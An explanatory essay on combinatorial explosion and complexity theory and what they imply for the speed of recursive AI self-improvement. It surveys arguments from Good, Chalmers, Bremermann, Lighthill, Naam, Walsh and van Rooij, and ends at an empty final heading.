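# Combinatorial explosion and the intelligence explosion: what the growth of search spaces implies for the speed of AI self-improvement

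## Search spaces, exponential cost and the idea of an intelligence explosion

In mathematics and computer science, combinatorial explosion is the exponential or faster growth in the number of candidate solutions as a problem gets larger. An intelligence explosion is a period, so far hypothetical, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which do the same in turn, so that AI capabilities rise very fast. The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who named it in 1965.

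Writers disagree about what combinatorial explosion implies for the speed of AI self-improvement. Some conclude that each gain in machine intelligence must be far harder to achieve than the last, so self-improving AI will speed up little or stall. Others reply that intelligence consists largely in avoiding exhaustive search, and a few add that more combinations also mean more possible new ideas.

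### Counting the candidates

The search space of a problem is the set of all its candidate solutions. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, drew a very small one in which White has three possible moves and Black has three possible replies to each. A machine has to compare the nine resulting positions before it picks White's move. If White then has three options for a second move, there are 27 positions.

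The number of options at each step is the branching factor, b, and the number of steps is the depth, d. Each step multiplies the number of paths by b, so d steps give b^d paths. Large searches become hard because the depth is in the exponent. In a ten-step search, doubling the number of options at every step multiplies the number of paths by about a thousand, while doubling the number of steps squares it.

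Shannon estimated that a typical chess position has about 30 legal moves. A move by White and a reply by Black then give roughly 10^3 possibilities, and a game of 40 such exchanges gives 10^120. He wrote that a machine examining one of these variations every microsecond would need over 10^90 years to choose its first move, though the division gives more than 10^106. Lecture slides from the University of Washington assume 35 options per turn and 100 turns, which gives about 10^154. No computer could finish either search, but the two estimates differ by 34 orders of magnitude because of their different assumptions, so they are a poor basis for any finer conclusion.

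The branching factor is also a rough average. *Physical Complexity of a Cognitive Artifact* (2025) finds that it stays nearly constant for Rubik's Cube until close to the end, while in chess it rises and falls during play. *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (2025) gets values of around 20 for chess by counting the distinct positions that players can reach after each turn. This count is smaller than the number of move sequences because different sequences often lead to the same position. The usual figure of 35 fits the middle of the game. For Go, *Learning to Play* (2026) gives about 200 options per turn and games of around 250 turns.

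### What more computing buys

Suppose a chess machine searches exhaustively, looking at every continuation to a fixed depth. Programmers measure that depth in plies. Lecture slides from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC) define a ply as one player's turn and a move as a turn by each player.

*Research Re* (2024) works out an example under tournament rules. A machine that evaluates a million positions per second has two hours for 40 moves, or 180 million positions per move. With 35 options per turn, five plies contain about 53 million final positions and six contain about 1.8 billion, so the machine completes the fifth ply and a small part of the sixth.

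Now give it a million times more computing. If the old depth was d and the new one is D, then

35^D = 10^6 × 35^d

and therefore

D − d = log₃₅(10^6) = 6 / log₁₀(35) ≈ 6 / 1.544 ≈ 3.9.

A millionfold increase in computation adds 3.9 plies to a chess search, or about two more turns for each player. It adds 2.6 plies in Go, with 200 options per turn, and 7.4 in checkers, where the branching factor is about 6.4 according to the UMBC slides. These figures apply to exhaustive search, but strong chess programs discard most continuations without examining them.

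The same logarithm appears wherever the number of steps needed grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Suppose an instance of size n takes 2^n steps and C steps are available. The largest solvable instance satisfies 2^n = C, so n = log₂C, and doubling C raises n by one. If computing power doubles every year, a system that can solve instances of size 50 today will solve size 51 next year and size 60 after a decade, when it will have about a thousand times as much computing power.

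For a problem that takes n² steps, by comparison, the largest solvable n is the square root of the available computing, C. Each doubling of computing multiplies that n by about 1.41, and ten doublings multiply it by 32. If computing grows exponentially, the largest solvable n therefore also grows exponentially when the problem takes n² steps, but only linearly when it takes 2^n steps. Much of the pessimistic case about self-improving AI is an application of this fact. However, n still increases under linear growth, and the value of each additional unit depends entirely on the problem.

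### Which problems cost this much

Computational complexity theory studies how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with the problem's size. Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* describes the central distinction as between reasonable growth, such as n or n², and unreasonable growth, such as 2^n. The first kind is polynomial, meaning that some fixed power of n bounds it, and the second is exponential. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the method taught in school takes about n² steps. Trying every possible proof of n symbols takes about 2^n steps, and Aaronson remarks that for n = 1,000 the universe will have decayed into black holes and radiation long before a computer finishes.

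Theorists call polynomial algorithms efficient and exponential ones inefficient, but these labels don't always match which algorithms are practical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* gives the example of an algorithm that takes 2^(0.000001n) steps, which counts as inefficient even though it would need only two steps at n = 1,000,000. An algorithm that takes 2^1000 × n steps counts as efficient, though nobody could ever run it. Aaronson defends the convention on the empirical grounds that, in practice, the polynomial algorithms people find are usually the usable ones, so the field has become comfortable equating polynomial with efficient.

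A problem with a huge search space does not necessarily take exponential time to solve. For example, there are n! ways to pair n candidates with n jobs, which is more than two billion billion for n = 20. If each candidate is suited to only some of the jobs, a computer could look for a pairing that suits everyone by trying them all, but there is a much faster way. In 1965 the mathematician Jack Edmonds gave a polynomial-time method for a more general version of this problem. The size of the search space indicates how long brute force would take, and a better algorithm may take far less time.

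For other problems nobody has found such an algorithm. The standard example is satisfiability, or SAT, the problem of deciding whether the variables in a logical formula can each be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. A formula with n variables has 2^n possible settings. Three terms describe the difference between SAT and the pairing problem.

- **P** is the class of problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. The pairing problem is in P.
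- **NP** is the class of problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, however hard the solution may be to find. A completed Sudoku is quick to check. The letters stand for "nondeterministic polynomial" and do not mean "non-polynomial"; every problem in P is also in NP.
- A problem is **NP-hard** if it is at least as hard as everything in NP, in the sense that an efficient procedure can translate any NP problem into it. A polynomial algorithm for a single NP-hard problem would therefore give polynomial algorithms for all of NP. SAT is NP-hard, and so is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for a short tour through a list of cities.

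Whether P equals NP is the most famous open question in the field. In 1956, before the terms existed, Kurt Gödel described a consequence of P = NP in a letter to John von Neumann, which Aaronson quotes. He observed that a fast method for finding proofs of a given length would let machines take over the mathematician's work on yes-or-no questions, apart from choosing axioms. Almost all complexity theorists assume that P ≠ NP and that no such method exists.

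Nobody has a confirmed proof that settles whether P = NP. On 28 November 2026, Basu and Sabin's *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (2026) still discussed what would follow "if" AI solved the problem. Five days earlier, OpenAI and Anthropic had each published a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP that concerns the number of arithmetic operations needed to evaluate polynomials. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Anthropic's proof had passed external machine checks, but there was no public record of a full review by human mathematicians, and the result would not by itself show that P ≠ NP.

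However, Twyman, in *Another AI Breakthrough*, reports an AI-produced method for solving 3-SAT, a restricted form of SAT, in less than exponential time. This would contradict the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the time needed grows exponentially. He says the two computer scientists who proposed the hypothesis are helping to lead the review, but his account relays a chatbot's explanation, so it is thin evidence. If the method survives review, the time needed for 3-SAT would still grow enormously, but each doubling of computing power would increase the solvable n by more than the last, and the straight line above would be too pessimistic for that problem.

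All these classes describe the worst case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines the running time of an algorithm at size n as the largest number of steps it needs on any input of that size, so one hard instance among billions is enough to set the figure. The running time on an average instance, or on the instances people actually want solved, can be far lower. This is often true for SAT, where algorithms finish in polynomial time on large families of practical instances. Factoring large numbers is more consistently hard. Most encryption on the internet relies on that difficulty and would be worthless if only a few rare numbers were hard to factor. A proof that a problem is hard in the worst case therefore leaves open how hard its typical instances are.

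### Good's argument

Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, argued in a 1959 lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), that once a machine is good enough, people can set it to designing a better one, and an "explosion" follows. He developed the idea more fully in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), where he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good wrote that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", and that human intelligence would fall far behind. He thought an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not to arrive within the twentieth century, a forecast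 that *Technological Singularity* quotes.

The process he described is now called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. Each generation only has to contribute to the next, so no single machine has to rewrite itself.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) sets the reasoning out as premises. He distinguishes AI of at least human level, AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human (AI+), and AI as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse (AI++). His premises are that there will be AI, that if there is AI, there will soon be AI+, and that if there is AI+, there will soon be AI++. Each holds only if nothing prevents it, such as a war or a deliberate ban. Good's argument that a machine better at design than its designers can produce a machine better than itself, and that its successor can do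 the same, supports the last premise.

Take-off speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Chalmers stipulates decades, to be conservative, but allows that years would not be unreasonable and that some people would expect days. Good's argument doesn't settle the speed. If its premises hold, it establishes that each machine can design a better one, but not how much better or how much work the design takes. Good's premises about capacity would still hold if each machine took ten times as long to design as the last, but that process could hardly be called an explosion.

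Chalmers later identified the assumption needed to fill this gap and called it the proportionality thesis. It holds that an increase in a designer's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) quotes the thesis and recasts it as the question of how much additional capacity for mental work an AI gets back when it invests its mental work in improving AI.

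Yudkowsky compares self-improvement to a pile of uranium, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that may split others. The reaction grows if each split causes more than one further split on average, and dies away if it causes fewer. He argues that self-improvement would bring large returns, but he also sets out the opposing case, which he calls the "intelligence fizzle". This case applies the chess calculation to AI research. On this view, most search spaces are exponentially vast and the easy discoveries come first, so the returns on self-improvement grow only as the logarithm of the work put in.

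The two sides disagree about whether the difficulty of making a more intelligent system grows exponentially with each further step in intelligence. Both can accept that the space of possible designs is exponentially large, since there are 2^n different programs of n bits. But a large search space does not always make a problem hard in practice. The pairing problem also has an enormous search space, and Edmonds found a fast algorithm for it. SAT has terrible worst cases, but its users seldom meet them.

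## The case that problem difficulty outgrows computing power

The claim that faster computers cannot overcome combinatorial explosion is older than Good's 1965 paper on the intelligence explosion. An early version was a calculation of how fast any computer could run, and it did not involve machines that improve themselves.

### A physical ceiling on computing

Hans Bremermann, a mathematician at the University of California, Berkeley, conjectured in *Optimization Through Evolution and Recombination* (1962) that no data-processing system, artificial or living, can process more than 2 × 10^47 bits per second per gram of its mass.

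The derivation combines two results from physics. A computer has to hold each bit in some physical state, such as an energy level, and Einstein's E = mc² caps the energy that a machine of mass m can use for this. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle makes a fast measurement of energy an imprecise one, because the error in the energy multiplied by the time taken is at least about h, Planck's constant. A machine that measures faster can therefore tell fewer energy levels apart. Together the two results leave it with at most mc²/h bits per second, which for one gram is

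(9 × 10^20) / (6.6 × 10^−27) ≈ 1.4 × 10^47.

Bremermann rounded this up and called the estimate generous. Existing computers are nowhere near it, as Principia Cybernetica Web's *Bremermann's Limit* notes.

He then compared the limit with the sizes of some search spaces. A grid of 100 × 100 cells, each black or white, has about 10^3000 possible patterns. A problem with 30 yes-or-no variables has about a billion candidate solutions, and one with 300 has about 10^90, which Bremermann considered beyond any computer. A computer with the mass of the Earth, running at his limit for as long as the Earth has existed, would process fewer than 10^93 bits, the figure that *Transcomputational Problems* uses as a concrete form of the limit. At one bit per candidate, this computer could check every candidate for 300 variables but not for 310.

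Bremermann wrote that such problems "will not be solved by sheer data processing quantity" and that researchers would have to find refinements and tricks to solve them. His main example was evolution. Even if a genome had only 10,000 genes with two variants each, there would be about 10^3000 possible genomes, and life has not tried them all.

But a method that avoids exhaustive search can also face a combinatorial explosion. Suppose two genes are both in state 0 and the organism's fitness is 1/2. Changing either gene alone lowers the fitness to 0, while changing both raises it to 1. A process that changes one gene at a time will stay where it is. If progress requires changing many genes at once, the number of combinations to try becomes enormous.

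Bremermann suspected that sexual reproduction helps organisms escape such dead ends, so he and a programmer, S. Salaff, tested a "mating game" on computers. They applied it to linear programming, which means finding the point that minimizes a linear function while satisfying a set of linear constraints. With four variables or fewer, the method came close to the solution in seconds. With eight, the whole population of candidates drifted to one side of the space and got stuck.

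The failure at eight variables was due to the mating game, so it isn't evidence that difficulty explodes with size. Bremermann chose linear programming because mathematicians already had efficient techniques for it, including George Dantzig's simplex method.

### The Lighthill report

A decade later, combinatorial explosion became an official explanation for the failures of AI. Britain's Science Research Council was receiving more and more applications for AI funding and asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician from outside the field, for an independent opinion. After two months of reading and talking to researchers, he wrote the *Lighthill Report* (1973), which singled out one general cause of the field's disappointments, the "failure to recognise the implications of the combinatorial explosion".

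He meant that as a program's store of knowledge grows, the number of ways to group its items grows explosively. Learning to recognise spoken words seemed feasible only for a tiny vocabulary, such as the ten digits. Researchers in theorem proving had hoped to turn the general procedures of mathematical logic into working programs, but he reported that the explosion rapidly cancelled out the advantages of faster computers.

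Lighthill found that the programs that worked relied on heuristics, by which he meant stored human knowledge about the problem. His best example was DENDRAL, which inferred the structure of molecules from mass-spectrometer readings. It succeeded because its developers had studied the relevant chemistry in great detail and built that knowledge into the program. Lighthill considered this dependence on human intelligence a "serious setback" to the more extreme hopes for AI. It would be a worse setback for self-improvement, because a machine that gets its heuristics only from people can't easily go beyond what those people know.

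The report badly damaged confidence in AI among British academics and funding bodies for almost a decade. It was a largely correct diagnosis of the programs of 1972 but a bad forecast. Lighthill wrote that recognizing handwritten characters appeared "completely out of reach" and saw poor prospects for machine translation, but both are now routine. Modern programs for these tasks learn most of their heuristics from data, an approach he had discussed but thought feasible only on a very small scale.

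### Naam's argument from chemistry

In 2014 Ramez Naam, a science-fiction writer who also taught at Singularity University, applied the argument to AI self-improvement in two posts on the novelist Charles Stross's blog. He argued against the idea of a "hard take-off", in which an AI bootstraps itself to godlike intelligence almost at once. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, he called this "almost certainly wrong", arguing that most real-world problems don't scale linearly.

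His main example was computational chemistry. A dollar in 2014 bought trillions of times more computing power than in the 1950s, when the field began, yet simulating molecules was still hard. An exact simulation requires solving the Schrödinger equation, which takes so much computation for more than a few electrons that, in his words, "no one bothers". Approximate methods run faster but can give wrong answers. The computation required by the fastest and least accurate methods grows as N², where N is the size of the system.

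Computing time grows exponentially with problem size for the exact method but only polynomially for the fastest approximations, so additional computing power increases the size of problem that can be handled much more with the approximations. The AI system AlphaFold later became well known for its work on protein folding, one of Naam's examples of a stubborn problem.

Naam then supposed, by analogy, that designing intelligence is also an N² problem. Naam concluded that an AI twice as intelligent as the entire team that built it could design a new AI "only 70% as intelligent as itself". Gwern quotes the original post at length in *Complexity no Bar to AI*.

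The arithmetic behind the 70% appears to be this. If cost grows as the square of intelligence, a designer with twice the ability can afford a design √2 times as intelligent. Dividing by the AI's own intelligence of 2 gives

√2 / 2 ≈ 0.71.

This calculation is mistaken because it assumes that a designer of intelligence 1 produces a system of intelligence 1, but in the example a team of intelligence 1 has just produced an AI of intelligence 2. The AI is twice as intelligent as the team, so its successor should be √2 times as intelligent as the system the team produced. The successor's intelligence would then be 2 × √2 ≈ 2.83, which is 41% higher than the AI's own.

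The updated post on Naam's own site corrects the result. The AI designs a successor 40% more intelligent than itself, that successor achieves a further 19% gain, and the gains keep shrinking until intelligence levels off at twice the original level. The correction changes the argument substantially, because in the first version the AI's first attempt produced a successor less intelligent than itself.

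### The spreadsheet

The second post, *Why AIs Won't Ascend in the Blink of an Eye*, presented a spreadsheet by Paul Baumbart, one of Naam's readers. As Gwern quotes it, the spreadsheet defines intelligence as the ability to do AI research and development, and assumes that an entity of intelligence 1 can create one of intelligence 2. It plots how intelligence grows under different assumptions about difficulty. Naam reported that linear difficulty led to runaway growth and that every other model Baumbart tried converged on a finite level. Exponential difficulty produced the lowest curve, and Naam thought it "not at all unlikely" that intelligence belonged in that category.

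With N² difficulty, each generation multiplies intelligence by the square root of the previous factor: first by 2, then 1.41, 1.19 and 1.09. With N³ difficulty, it is the cube root. Almost every case converges because any exponent above 1 makes the factors shrink towards 1 quickly enough for their product to stay finite.

The table shows the level at which growth stops under the same rule for several difficulty laws, with the intelligence of the original human team set at 1.

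| Cost of designing intelligence N | First AI | Second AI | Eventual ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | 2 | 4 | none |
| N^1.1 | 2 | 3.76 | 2,048 |
| N^1.5 | 2 | 3.17 | 8 |
| N² | 2 | 2.83 | 4 |
| N³ | 2 | 2.52 | 2.83 |
| e^N | 2 | 2.69 | 3.15 |

With an exponent of 1.1 the process converges, as Naam said it would, but at about two thousand times the ability of the team that started it. Few people would call that a failure to take off. Naam allowed for this, writing that there is no take-off unless difficulty is linear or "very close" to linear. The outcome therefore depends almost entirely on the exponent, which the posts do not measure. Naam took the value of 2 from chemistry, and the difficulty of simulating molecules is not obviously a guide to the difficulty of designing minds.

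Naam did have more direct evidence. He argued that corporations already have greater than human intelligence and work on improving themselves. Intel used tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors, which then ran the software for designing the next generation. This loop helped to drive Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, but the doublings did not come any faster. In *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity*, a debate with the writer George Dvorsky, he added the example of drug development, where progress has slowed so steadily that people call the trend "Eroom's law" ("Moore" spelled backwards).

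The Intel example counts against a hard take-off, but it doesn't fit the spreadsheet either. Doubling at a constant rate is exponential growth, whereas all the non-linear curves in the spreadsheet flatten out. The model leaves out whatever kept Intel's progress going.

### Copying and additional computing

The essayist Gwern made two main criticisms of the model. One is that an AI never has to build a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself, because it can copy itself. A copy is as intelligent as the original and takes almost no work to design. This is a good objection to the original post, but a weaker one to the corrected version, in which each successor is better than its designer anyway.

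In a reply to both posts, though, the novelist William Hertling described another way that copying matters. He guessed that there are at most a few thousand very strong human chess players, while millions of computers can run the best chess program. The same would happen with a general AI. If the first one needs 10,000 computers and computing power doubles every 18 months, the same AI will need about 100 computers after ten years and one after twenty. Its owners could then run thousands of copies, or one copy thousands of times faster, without improving its design.

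Hertling nevertheless agreed with Naam that a hard take-off is unlikely, adding that an AI would have to test each change it might make to itself. If it has 1,000 candidate changes and each takes 10 hours of training and 2 hours of testing, trying them one at a time takes 1.4 years. The first AI would be too large to run many tests in parallel. Hertling expected a "soft take-off" over a couple of decades, driven mostly by cheaper hardware.

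Gwern's other criticism is that the model holds computing fixed. The convergence in the spreadsheet describes how much intelligence each new unit of computation adds. The same pattern can equally be described as each doubling of intelligence taking more computation than the last, which doesn't imply a ceiling. An AI that needs more computers can try to get them. Naam acknowledged part of this when he said that the curves excluded general improvements in hardware but included improvements that the AI designed for itself.

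Without that assumption, steady growth in computing can cancel the whole slowdown that Naam derived from the N² law. If the law still holds, doubling the computing is worth as much as doubling the designer's ability, and the available computing doubles with each generation after the first AI, then the second AI has intelligence 2 × √(2 × 2) = 4 and the third has 2 × √(4 × 4) = 8. Intelligence continues to double every generation without limit.

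The sceptics' argument is much stronger if difficulty grows exponentially. If reaching intelligence N requires e^N units of computing, doubling the computing each generation raises intelligence by an amount that approaches 0.7 units per generation, so growth becomes linear. Dvorsky and Naam discuss this version too, and Naam says that for NP-hard problems, exponentially more computing power gives "something like linear progress". Sceptics should rely on this argument rather than the one from N².

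Gwern also objected that Naam wrote of "escape velocity", as if self-improvement mattered only if it went on forever. Neither Good nor the writer Vernor Vinge, who popularised the idea of a technological singularity, required that. Even in the corrected N² model, with computing power fixed, the AI reaches four times the ability of the entire organisation that built the first AI before growth stops.

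Small advantages can also have large effects. Gwern gives the example of the chess program Komodo, whose 2016 rating implies an expected score of 94% in a single game against Magnus Carlsen at his peak. If that were its chance of winning each game, Komodo would win about 99.8% of five-game matches.

### Walsh's argument from computational complexity

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Toby Walsh (2016), an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, expected machines to surpass people within 30 or 40 years. But he disputed that their intelligence would then grow exponentially, partly because of complexity theory: "Even exponential improvements are no match for computational complexity."

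Some algorithms take a number of steps that grows even faster than exponentially. Suppose an algorithm takes n! steps on an instance of size n, and computing power doubles every year. Moving from instances of size 20 to size 21 multiplies the work by 21, so it takes 4.4 years. Moving from 100 to 101 takes 6.7 years. Progress slows even though computing power grows exponentially. Some problems are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer every instance correctly, regardless of the hardware. The standard example is determining whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop running.

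Walsh granted that much of complexity theory concerns the worst case, and that AI largely consists of using heuristics on problems that are intractable in the worst case. But he argued that there are also fundamental limits to how good heuristics can be, so a superhuman intelligence will still be unable to solve some classes of problems well, "even approximately".

This is probably true, but Walsh's conclusion doesn't follow from it. The hard problems would limit self-improvement only if an AI had to solve them to improve AI, and Walsh gives no reason to think it would. People design AI systems without solving undecidable problems or finding exact answers to large NP-hard ones. In a passage that Gwern quotes, Aaronson makes the related point that machines would only need imperfect heuristics better than ours to outdo people.

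Even a proof that a problem is extremely hard can fail to rule out solving the cases that matter in practice. The computer scientist Larry Stockmeyer proved that any circuit able to decide a certain class of logical formulas needs more gates than there are atoms in the observable universe, even though each formula fits into eight lines of text. *Transcomputational Problems* adds that a small algorithm might still solve every such formula that anyone would ever generate.

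Nathan Myhrvold, formerly Microsoft's chief technology officer, used a similar argument to reassure mathematicians. He wrote that some mathematical problems will always be challenging or impossible for computers, so people who work at that boundary need never fear running out of work. Gwern replies that chess and Go, Myhrvold's own examples of what AI can do, have the same kind of computational hardness that was supposed to protect mathematicians' work.

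Walsh made a more promising argument in the same paper, based on diminishing returns. An AI could improve itself infinitely many times and still gain only a finite amount. If each improvement is half the size of the last, the system might never more than double its intelligence. He also cited what Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and Mark Greaves called the "complexity brake". They argued that the more deeply scientists understand a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to make further progress, and that this slows efforts to understand cognition.

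The complexity brake is harder to answer than the theorems. It concerns research in practice, including all the approximations and shortcuts people can find, so pointing out that worst cases are rare does not rebut it. It is also an empirical claim, since researchers can in principle measure whether progress in AI requires steadily more work and how fast that amount grows.

### What the sceptical position has to assume

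For combinatorial explosion to make self-improvement stall or slow to a crawl, three things have to be true.

1. **The difficulty of designing a more intelligent system grows exponentially, or nearly so, with its intelligence.** It is not enough for difficulty to grow faster than linearly, because under an N² law ordinary exponential growth in computing restores steady doubling. Naam supports a steep law by analogy with chemistry and Walsh by pointing out that some problems are extremely hard. Neither measured the cost of designing intelligence.

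2. **No cheaper method of design exists, or AI systems cannot find it.** The sceptical calculations treat the difficulty law as fixed, but the cost of solving a problem depends on the method. Eight variables defeated Bremermann's mating game when the simplex method was already available. A sceptic therefore has to explain why research on AI would not turn up its own equivalents, or why the search for them would itself become exponentially expensive.

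3. **Resources do not grow fast enough to compensate.** If difficulty is exponential, this is easy to satisfy, because even computing that doubles every year buys only linear progress. If difficulty follows a power law, computing would have to stop growing or grow slowly. Physics doesn't supply that limit any time soon, since Bremermann's ceiling is so far above existing machines. Money, energy and the time it takes to build chips and data centres might.

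## Whether hardness theorems bind an intelligent system

The sceptics discussed so far argued mostly from analogies with chemistry, drug development and chip design. Other writers have tried to prove that machines cannot reach human intelligence or go far beyond it. Complexity theory can supply such a proof only if building a more intelligent system requires solving a problem that theorists have shown to be hard, and every attempt described here is weakest in arguing that it does.

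### Extendible methods

In his paper on the singularity, Chalmers argued that if people created human-level AI by an extendible method, AI beyond human level would soon follow. An extendible method is one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale University, replied in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* in 2012 that no such method exists unless P = NP.

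Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon describe the argument in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012). McDermott's version of an extendible method produces a series of programs. Each program must solve, in polynomial time, every instance of an NP-complete problem up to some size, and that size must grow from one program to the next. (NP-complete problems, such as SAT, are the NP-hard problems that are also in NP.) Anyone with such a method could solve a large SAT instance by improving the program until it handled instances of that size, then running it. If the improvements were also quick to make, the whole procedure would solve SAT in polynomial time and P would equal NP.

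The deduction is valid, but the definition of an extendible method is far too strict. Muehlhauser and Salamon object that an intelligence explosion only requires programs to improve themselves until they vastly outperform people. People can't solve all SAT instances in polynomial time either, so a machine could outperform them by a wide margin at everything they do and still fail McDermott's test.

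Chalmers himself replies to a more general claim by McDermott, that no method is extendible without limit, and doesn't mention P and NP. He says a small, finite extension is enough for his purposes, because he uses extendible methods only to get from human-level AI to AI somewhat above that level. He doubts any single method would go much further, and expects more intelligent systems to keep finding new ones.

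### The proportionality thesis

For every later step, Chalmers relies on the proportionality thesis, that a gain of δ in a designer's intelligence yields an equal gain in the systems it can design. He claims this only within a certain class of systems. If the first AI designs a successor better by δ, that successor can design one better by a further δ. After n generations the total gain is nδ.

McDermott objected that a series of increases will reach a limit if each is exponentially smaller than the last, as in Walsh's example of gains that halve every time. Chalmers answered that his definitions exclude this case, because a system counts as the next generation only if it exceeds the previous one by at least a fixed positive δ.

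Chalmers is formally right, but a definition can't guarantee that the next generation will exist. Someone who expects shrinking gains can restate the objection as the claim that, beyond some point, no system will be able to design a successor that is a full δ better. The dispute is then about whether the thesis is true. Chalmers more or less accepts this, writing that the success of his argument may depend largely on the thesis and on "the structure of intelligence space", and he regrets that none of the commentators focused on either.

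A parody that Chalmers takes from a discussion at Berkeley shows how much the proportionality thesis matters. A superteacher is someone who surpasses every existing teacher at teaching. Training teachers is one kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. The argument has the same form as Good's, but hardly anyone would believe it. A teacher who is 10% better than a colleague doesn't necessarily produce pupils who teach 10% better, and the capacity of the human brain limits what any training can achieve. The thesis therefore seems to fail for teaching, which is enough to stop the explosion without any theorem about computation.

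AI design may be different, since the designer can change the equivalent of the brain as well as the lessons. This is a reason to think the thesis could hold for AI, but it is far from enough to show that it does.

Chalmers suggests that even if the thesis fails and algorithms are already close to their limits, speed and numbers might produce something close to superintelligence. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. It would have to work about 160 million times as fast as the entire project. Whether anyone could build such a being depends on hardware and on how much of the work consists of waiting for experiments. Hardness theorems don't settle this, because they describe how the computation a problem requires grows with its size, but not how fast a machine can run.

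### Proofs from computability

Some sceptics rely on what computers can't do, however long they run. Selmer Bringsjord, who wrote another of the 26 responses, classified systems by the functions they can compute. He argued that an ordinary computer can never create a system in a higher class, so ordinary AI can never lead to AI far beyond human level. He also placed human minds in a higher class than ordinary computers. Chalmers replied that mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein may all belong to the same class, which would leave plenty of room for more intelligent machines. And if nature contains processes that no computer can reproduce, an AI able to manipulate physical objects might build a machine that exploits them.

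*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) applies a computability result to self-improvement more directly. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a machine with abilities as broad as a person's. The paper argues that no computable procedure can certify AGI both soundly (never approving a system that lacks it) and completely (approving every system that has it), even if the AI itself carries out the procedure. It concludes that recursive self-improvement is impossible if it relies on such certification to make decisions.

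That still allows nearly every realistic form of self-improvement. A developer can give up completeness and consider only designs simple enough to verify, or it can give up soundness, test each new system on a sample of tasks and accept some risk of error. AI companies already do the latter when they compare a new model with an old one on benchmarks. The limit still matters in practice, because a sample of tests can miss a defect and a defective system may go on to design its successor.

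*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues more broadly that AGI is impossible, because producing it would require modelling systems that mathematics cannot adequately model. This argument concerns human-level AI in general and does not obviously depend on combinatorial explosion. It also assumes that designers must have an adequate model of intelligence to produce it, though natural evolution produced intelligence without one. When Igor Aleksander claimed that greater-than-human AI would require a complete cognitive psychology, Chalmers answered that machine learning and artificial evolution might take a quite different route from human intelligence.

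### The claim that human-like behaviour is too hard to learn

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) give a much more detailed proof in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They accept, for the sake of argument, that human cognition is a form of computation, but claim to prove that creating human-like AI by learning from data is intractable.

Their theorem concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw examples from a distribution D. Each example pairs a situation, written as a string of up to n bits, with something a person might do in it. B is the finite set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the subset that people might show in situation s. The engineer has to find a program, no longer than a given limit K, for an algorithm A that satisfies

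Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n).

The left side is the probability that A does something human-like in a situation drawn from D. The fraction on the right is the score random guessing would get. If people might show two of eight possible behaviours, guessing is right 25% of the time, and A has to be right slightly more often than that. The margin ε(n) can be small, but for large n it must be at least 1/n^d for some constant d. The engineer's method only has to succeed with probability δ(n), which must meet the same kind of minimum.

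The other assumptions mostly make the engineer's task easier:

- The examples are unbiased samples from the true distribution, with no noise or errors.
- The engineer may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet.
- An algorithm that meets the requirement exists.
- The programming language can express at least feedforward neural networks, logical circuits or something equivalent to finite-state machines.
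- Every candidate algorithm may run in polynomial time, so the difficulty can lie entirely in finding the right one.

"Intractable" here means NP-hard, so the conclusion also depends on the standard conjecture that no efficient algorithm, even a randomized one, solves NP-hard problems.

The proof starts from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. A computer receives samples (x, y), where x is a string of n bits and y is a single bit, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either some efficient program of at most a given size predicts y from x every time, or no program of that size is right with probability greater than

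1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−c)),

where c is a constant between 0 and 1. The computer has to determine which. For n = 10,000 and c = 1/2, the second case allows an advantage over coin-tossing of about one in 10^30. The two cases could hardly be further apart, yet Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling them apart is intractable.

Now suppose that a fast method for learning human-like behaviour exists. We could treat each x as a situation and each y as a behaviour, and give the method samples from Perfect-vs-Chance. We would run it many times, test each resulting program on fresh samples and keep the best. If that program did noticeably better than chance, we would answer that a perfect program exists, and otherwise that none does. This procedure would be fast and very probably correct, which contradicts Hirahara's result. Van Rooij and colleagues therefore conclude that the fast learning method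 can't exist.

They conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", wrong in exponentially many situations however impressive it looks. They extend the claim to separate abilities such as language and reasoning. They argue that building these one at a time wouldn't help, because anyone who could then combine them efficiently would have an efficient way to build the whole, which they hold to be impossible. In a later paper, *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, van Rooij and Guest write that the sun will die out before machine learning creates AGI.

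### The gap in the proof

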